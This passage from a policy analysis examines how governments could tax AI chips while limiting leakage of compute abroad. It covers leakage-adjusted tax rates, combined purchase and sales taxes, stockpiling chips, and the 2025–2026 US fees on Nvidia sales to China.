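Each country's share of compute is also uncertain. In Epoch AI's May 2025 count of GPU clusters, the United States had about 75 per cent and China 15, though the Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese figures from such data as lower bounds. With those shares, leakage from an American tax would be 20 per cent in the middle case, or 11 per cent without China. The American share may also shrink. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have around 15 per cent of compute, Europe 5 and other countries 11, which leaves about 69 per cent for the United States. Leakage in the middle case would then be 24 per cent, and more of it would go to countries that by then had the power and buildings to use the chips.

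## Policies that act on the chip price itself

A government that expects its compute tax to lower chip prices abroad can adjust the tax rate to allow for leakage. It can also try to keep the price from falling by taxing chip sellers or buying some of the supply. Climate economists have worked out both approaches for fossil fuels, but nobody appears to have tested the chip versions derived below.

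### A tax rate that allows for leakage

Suppose that every chip in use does D dollars' worth of harm, wherever it runs. If the leakage rate is L and home buyers give up one chip, the world ends up with only 1 − L fewer chips, so the country avoids D × (1 − L) of harm. The cost to the buyer who goes without is at most the tax, since a buyer who valued the chip more would have paid it. The government should therefore raise the tax until the two are equal:

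tax per chip = D × (1 − L)

If the harm is $10,000 per chip, the leakage rates calculated earlier imply an American tax of $4,800 per chip in the first year, $8,200 in the middle case and $9,300 in the long run. The corresponding European tax would be $1,700, $5,100 and $7,600. Taken literally, the formula implies a tax that starts low and rises as chip makers become able to cut output.

*Carbon Taxation if Liquefied Coal will not Substitute Oil* derives a similar factor for a regional carbon price and finds that it probably differs a lot between fuels. The factor could also differ between accelerators. Taxing chips that cloud companies design for themselves should cause less leakage than taxing standard GPUs, so the tax on those chips would be higher.

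Different rates for different users are harder to justify. *Energy Taxes and Cost-Effective Unilateral Climate Policy* (Sørensen, 2018) recommends lower carbon taxes for industries that would lose production to foreign competitors, which for compute would mean a lower tax on work that can easily relocate. But the tax's effect on chip prices gives no reason for such a discount, because a standard GPU is equally useful to a foreign buyer no matter who gave it up. Böhringer and colleagues also find that separate carbon prices for energy-intensive industry and the rest of the economy save the United States or the EU very little compared with one uniform price.

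If a leaked chip does k times as much harm abroad as it would at home, the tax should instead be D × (1 − kL), and any tax makes things worse once k exceeds 1/L. For an American tax in the middle case, that threshold is about 5.6. In the first year it is only 1.9, so a government that thinks foreign developers are twice as dangerous as its own should not begin with a purchase tax.

### The gain or loss from cheaper chips

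A lower chip price also moves money between countries. A country that imports chips pays less for the ones it still buys, which is a reason to set a higher tax:

tax per chip = D × (1 − L) + net imports × price effect

The price effect is the amount by which one more chip bought at home raises the world price. The country pays that increase on every chip it imports. For the EU, which has 5 per cent of demand and no chip makers of its own, the total added cost of one more chip is about 2.6 per cent of the chip's price if all elasticities equal 1, or roughly $1,000 on a $40,000 accelerator. A small tax would therefore benefit the EU at chip sellers' expense, even if AI did no harm. Böhringer and colleagues find the same pattern in fuel markets, where importers gain and exporters lose from a climate policy that lowers world prices.

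They separate this motive from concern about leakage by requiring the taxing country to compensate all others for their losses, so that it gains nothing by pushing down the price. In the competitive chip model, this requirement removes the second term and leaves D × (1 − L).

The United States is in a different position because Nvidia is American. In the earlier example with spare capacity, Nvidia charges 60 for a chip that costs 20 to make, and the taxing country accounts for 70 per cent of the market. If that country also owns Nvidia, then for each chip the world stops buying, it loses 40 in margin and another 12 from the lower price on the chips it still sells abroad. A purchase tax therefore benefits the country only if each chip does more than 52 of harm, or 87 per cent of its price.

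Nvidia's margin already limits chip use much as a tax would, which is a serious objection to adding a modest American tax on top of it. Foreign shareholders would bear part of the loss, so less harm would be needed to justify the tax for Americans. A government that thinks a frontier training run could cause a catastrophe may also judge the harm to be far greater than the price of the chips. But a government that wants only to correct a small harm may do better to leave the chip price alone.

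### Taxing sales as well as purchases

A purchase tax falls on buyers in the taxing country. A sales tax, as the term is used here, falls on every chip that the country's companies sell, at home or abroad. The choice between them would not matter if every country took part. *Efficient Climate Policy in the Presence of Free Riders* (Hoel 1994) points out that, for fossil fuels, the two taxes have different effects when some countries stay out. Unlike a tax on consumption, a tax on extraction raises the world price, so other countries burn less fuel but also extract more.

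A country can combine the two taxes so that their effects on the price offset each other. Weisbach, Kortum and colleagues (2022), in *Trade, Leakage, and the Design of a Carbon Tax*, derive the cheapest combination:

supply tax / demand tax = foreign demand response / foreign supply response

How the tax should be split between supply and demand depends on how much foreign buyers and sellers change their quantities for a given change in price. If foreign buyers respond strongly and foreign sellers weakly, most of the tax should fall on supply. Unless production can relocate, the tax rates on supply and demand add up to the full harm per unit, with no discount for leakage. In a simulation of a tax by the OECD countries, adding an extraction tax to a tax on domestic fuel use nearly doubles the cut in world emissions at any given cost. The advantage shrinks if foreign extractors respond strongly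 to the price.

This approach looks better suited to chips than to fuel. OECD countries extracted only about 27 per cent of the world's fossil carbon in the simulation's data, whereas American companies design most accelerators. The table applies the competitive chip model to the United States, which has 78 per cent of demand and is assumed to have 90 per cent of supply. All elasticities are 1, the two tax rates add up to 20 per cent, and changes in quantity are percentages of the world total.

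| Purchase tax | Sales tax | World price | Home compute | Compute abroad | Rival sellers' output | World compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | −7.8% | −9.5 | +1.7 | −0.8 | −7.8 |
| 10.7% | 9.3% | 0% | −8.4 | 0 | 0 | −8.4 |
| 6.25% | 13.75% | +3.8% | −7.8 | −0.8 | +0.4 | −8.6 |
| 0% | 20% | +9.0% | −7.0 | −2.0 | +0.9 | −9.0 |

With a purchase tax of 10.7 per cent and a sales tax of 9.3 per cent, the world chip price does not change and no compute leaks abroad. Weisbach and colleagues' rule sets the purchase tax at 6.25 per cent and the sales tax at 13.75 per cent. It puts more of the tax on sales because foreign buyers outnumber rival sellers in this example.

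The result also holds when Nvidia sets the price. In the spare-capacity example, a purchase tax of 20 leaves 33 chips in the world, 18.9 at home and 14.1 abroad. A purchase tax of 10 with a sales tax of 7 also leaves 33 chips, but 21 are at home and 12 abroad. The number abroad is the same as before any tax. Nvidia's profit is the same under both policies, but with the combined taxes the government collects 441 instead of 378, and home buyers pay 70 per chip instead of 73. Foreign buyers lose the discount they would get under the purchase tax alone. The government could collect both taxes as a single tax of 17 on every chip, with a refund of 10 on chips sold abroad.

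The obvious weakness of a sales tax is that it raises the world chip price, which encourages rival suppliers that don't pay the tax to expand. Under the 20 per cent sales tax in the table, these rivals replace 9 per cent of the chips that taxed sellers stop making, or 23 per cent if their supply elasticity is 3 instead of 1. Even the higher share is modest, because rivals start with so little of the market and many of them need the same factories and memory as Nvidia. Over a decade they could replace more, especially if China treated the tax as another reason to build its own chip industry.

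Foreign governments might also retaliate against a tax that makes chips more expensive for their companies. Sørensen warns that border adjustments could break World Trade Organization rules and start trade wars, and a charge on exported chips could provoke the same reaction. The combination that leaves the world price unchanged is the easiest to defend, since foreign buyers pay what they paid before. If the United States set a higher sales tax, it could share some of the revenue with countries that buy chips.

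A broad chip tax also raises costs for harmless uses. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists drug development, epidemiology, weather forecasting and fraud detection. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that chips are an input to other companies' products, so the cost builds up through each stage of production. These are good arguments against taxing chips to raise money, but they are weaker if chips do harm that their buyers don't pay for. Even then, the tax would apply to weather forecasting as well as dangerous training runs. Refunds for approved uses would help, but the tax authority would then have to check how the chips were used.

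ITIF also objects that investment would move abroad. This objection is much weaker against a sales tax, because a company that moves to Brazil would still pay the same tax on its next Nvidia chip.

However, a sales tax does little while output is fixed. In the example where Nvidia can make only 30 chips, it charges 70 and earns 50 on each. It would pay a sales tax of up to 20 per chip entirely out of that margin and still sell 30 chips. In the competitive model, if the supply elasticity is 0.2, a 10 per cent purchase tax must be paired with a sales tax of about 43 per cent to keep the world price from falling. A sales tax would raise a lot of money, but it would probably not prevent leakage in the first year unless it was very high.

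### Buying chips to keep them unused

When sellers will not cut output, a government can buy some of it. Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, proposes that a climate coalition buy foreign fuel deposits that are barely worth exploiting, which their owners will sell cheaply, and leave them in the ground. A slightly higher fuel price then no longer increases foreign supply. The coalition can cut its own extraction without causing other countries to extract more, and in his model the result is as good as if every country had joined.

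The nearest equivalent for chips is to buy finished accelerators and store them. If the United States levied a 20 per cent purchase tax and the world price stayed the same, American buyers would give up chips equal to 15.6 per cent of world output. The government would have to buy all of those chips to keep the price from falling. At the latest quarter's rate of Nvidia's data-centre sales, about $430 billion a year, this would cost $67 billion a year, and the tax would raise $54 billion a year towards it. World compute in use would fall by the full 15.6 per cent, even with fixed supply, because none of those chips would go abroad.

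Government purchases of chips to keep the price up would be odd to defend in public and expensive to continue. The government would have to buy more every year and hold each chip until it was obsolete, since selling it would push the price down again. Paying chip makers to leave capacity idle instead would save on materials, but not much at first, because Nvidia has already committed to buying wafers and memory.

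The limits Harstad lists apply even more strongly to chips. Countries may search for new deposits in the hope of selling them, and may invest too much in cheaper extraction. A government can also nationalise a deposit after selling it, though he suggests that the coalition could lease it instead. Coal seams are at least fixed in place, whereas a chip maker paid not to use one clean room can build another, and a company that never planned to make accelerators could announce a factory to get paid for cancelling it. Buying out chip production would also be expensive, because memory makers and Nvidia earn large profits on most of their current products.

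Buying chips could still work as a temporary measure. A government could store them for a year or two while factories already under construction opened, then stop buying once chip makers had cut their production plans. A legal limit on the number of chips sold would have the same effect without the purchases, if the government had authority over the sellers.

### The American fees on chips for China

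The United States has already charged for chip exports, though only to China and not to reduce compute. In 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain Chinese sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that for the more powerful H200, President Trump first asked for 50 per cent and Huang offered 15 before they settled on 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

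The government collected the 25 per cent through the January 2026 chip tariff, which exempts chips for American data centres. Nvidia's chips are made in Asia, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the company sent them through the United States so that the tariff would apply. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that the proclamation rules this out. The tariff therefore works as a tax on exports, as Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026) argues.

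The label matters because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Tax Policy Center, another Washington think tank, raised this problem with the 15 per cent deal. It also warned that the charge would make American chips less competitive in China. It cited a Wall Street estimate that the deal would raise about $2 billion.

The H200 fee probably raised less. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in its latest quarter before halting shipments (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). If the fee applied to all of those sales, it raised about $600 million.

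Chinese chip designers already dominated their home market by the time H200s arrived in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Years of American bans and Beijing's own import limits probably contributed much more to this than the export fee did, so it is weak evidence that such a fee helps rivals. ByteDance and Tencent also had to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland.

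A fee on chip exports to one country would not prevent leakage from a compute tax. A fee on sales to China, for example, reduces demand from Chinese buyers, which makes chips cheaper or easier to get for everyone else. To keep the price abroad from falling, the fee would have to cover sales to all foreign buyers. The American fee on sales to China also replaced a ban, so it allowed more chips into the country than before.

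Ramzanali lists two kinds of chip tax under the same heading, a tax on computer equipment and an "AI chip tariff or export fee", but these policies affect untaxed developers differently. A tax on equipment bought at home or a tariff on chips for domestic use makes chips cheaper abroad, while an export fee on all foreign sales makes them more expensive there.

### Who could tax every chip

The United States has the widest reach over chip designers, since it could tax Nvidia, AMD and Google on their worldwide sales. The constitutional ban on export taxes covers goods exported from a US state, so a tax on chips shipped straight from Taiwan to a foreign buyer might be lawful, but the companies would certainly challenge it. They could also try to move their chip businesses abroad, which would be slow and would not free them from American export controls. A sales tax would have to include the chips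 Google makes for its own data centres, or it would favour Google's chips over Nvidia's.

Taiwan could tax TSMC, which makes chips for nearly all of these designers. Most of the revenue would come from foreigners, and Weisbach and colleagues find that a net exporter has an extra reason to tax supply if it does not have to compensate its customers. But a percentage tax on TSMC's prices would be a small part of what a developer pays. Nvidia's costs are about a quarter of its revenue, so even an 80 per cent tax on everything it buys would add only 20 cents per dollar of sales. A fixed charge per AI chip would be more practical, although TSMC would need to separate wafers for AI chips from wafers for phone chips.

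Taiwan would also be taxing its most important ally. The United States could respond with tariffs or press TSMC to move production to Arizona faster. Taiwan might then have to tax TSMC's chips wherever they are made, and the United States would have little reason to allow that for chips made in Arizona.

South Korea could tax high-bandwidth memory from SK hynix and Samsung. The tax would affect most accelerators, regardless of who designed or manufactured them. Micron, the third producer, is American and would not pay it. While memory is as scarce as it is now, Micron could not replace much Korean output for several years, but it could charge more. In the first years, the Korean memory makers may have to pay the tax themselves under long-term contracts that fix a price range, instead of passing it on to chip buyers.

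A joint tax would deal with much of the competition between these suppliers. Weisbach and colleagues recommend bringing countries whose supply responds strongly to price into a carbon-tax coalition, because the countries left outside can then expand supply less. For chips, a coalition of the United States, Taiwan and South Korea would cover most of the supply chain, even if the countries that buy the chips did not join. Each member would still want to collect the tax at its own stage of production, because the government that collects it keeps the money.
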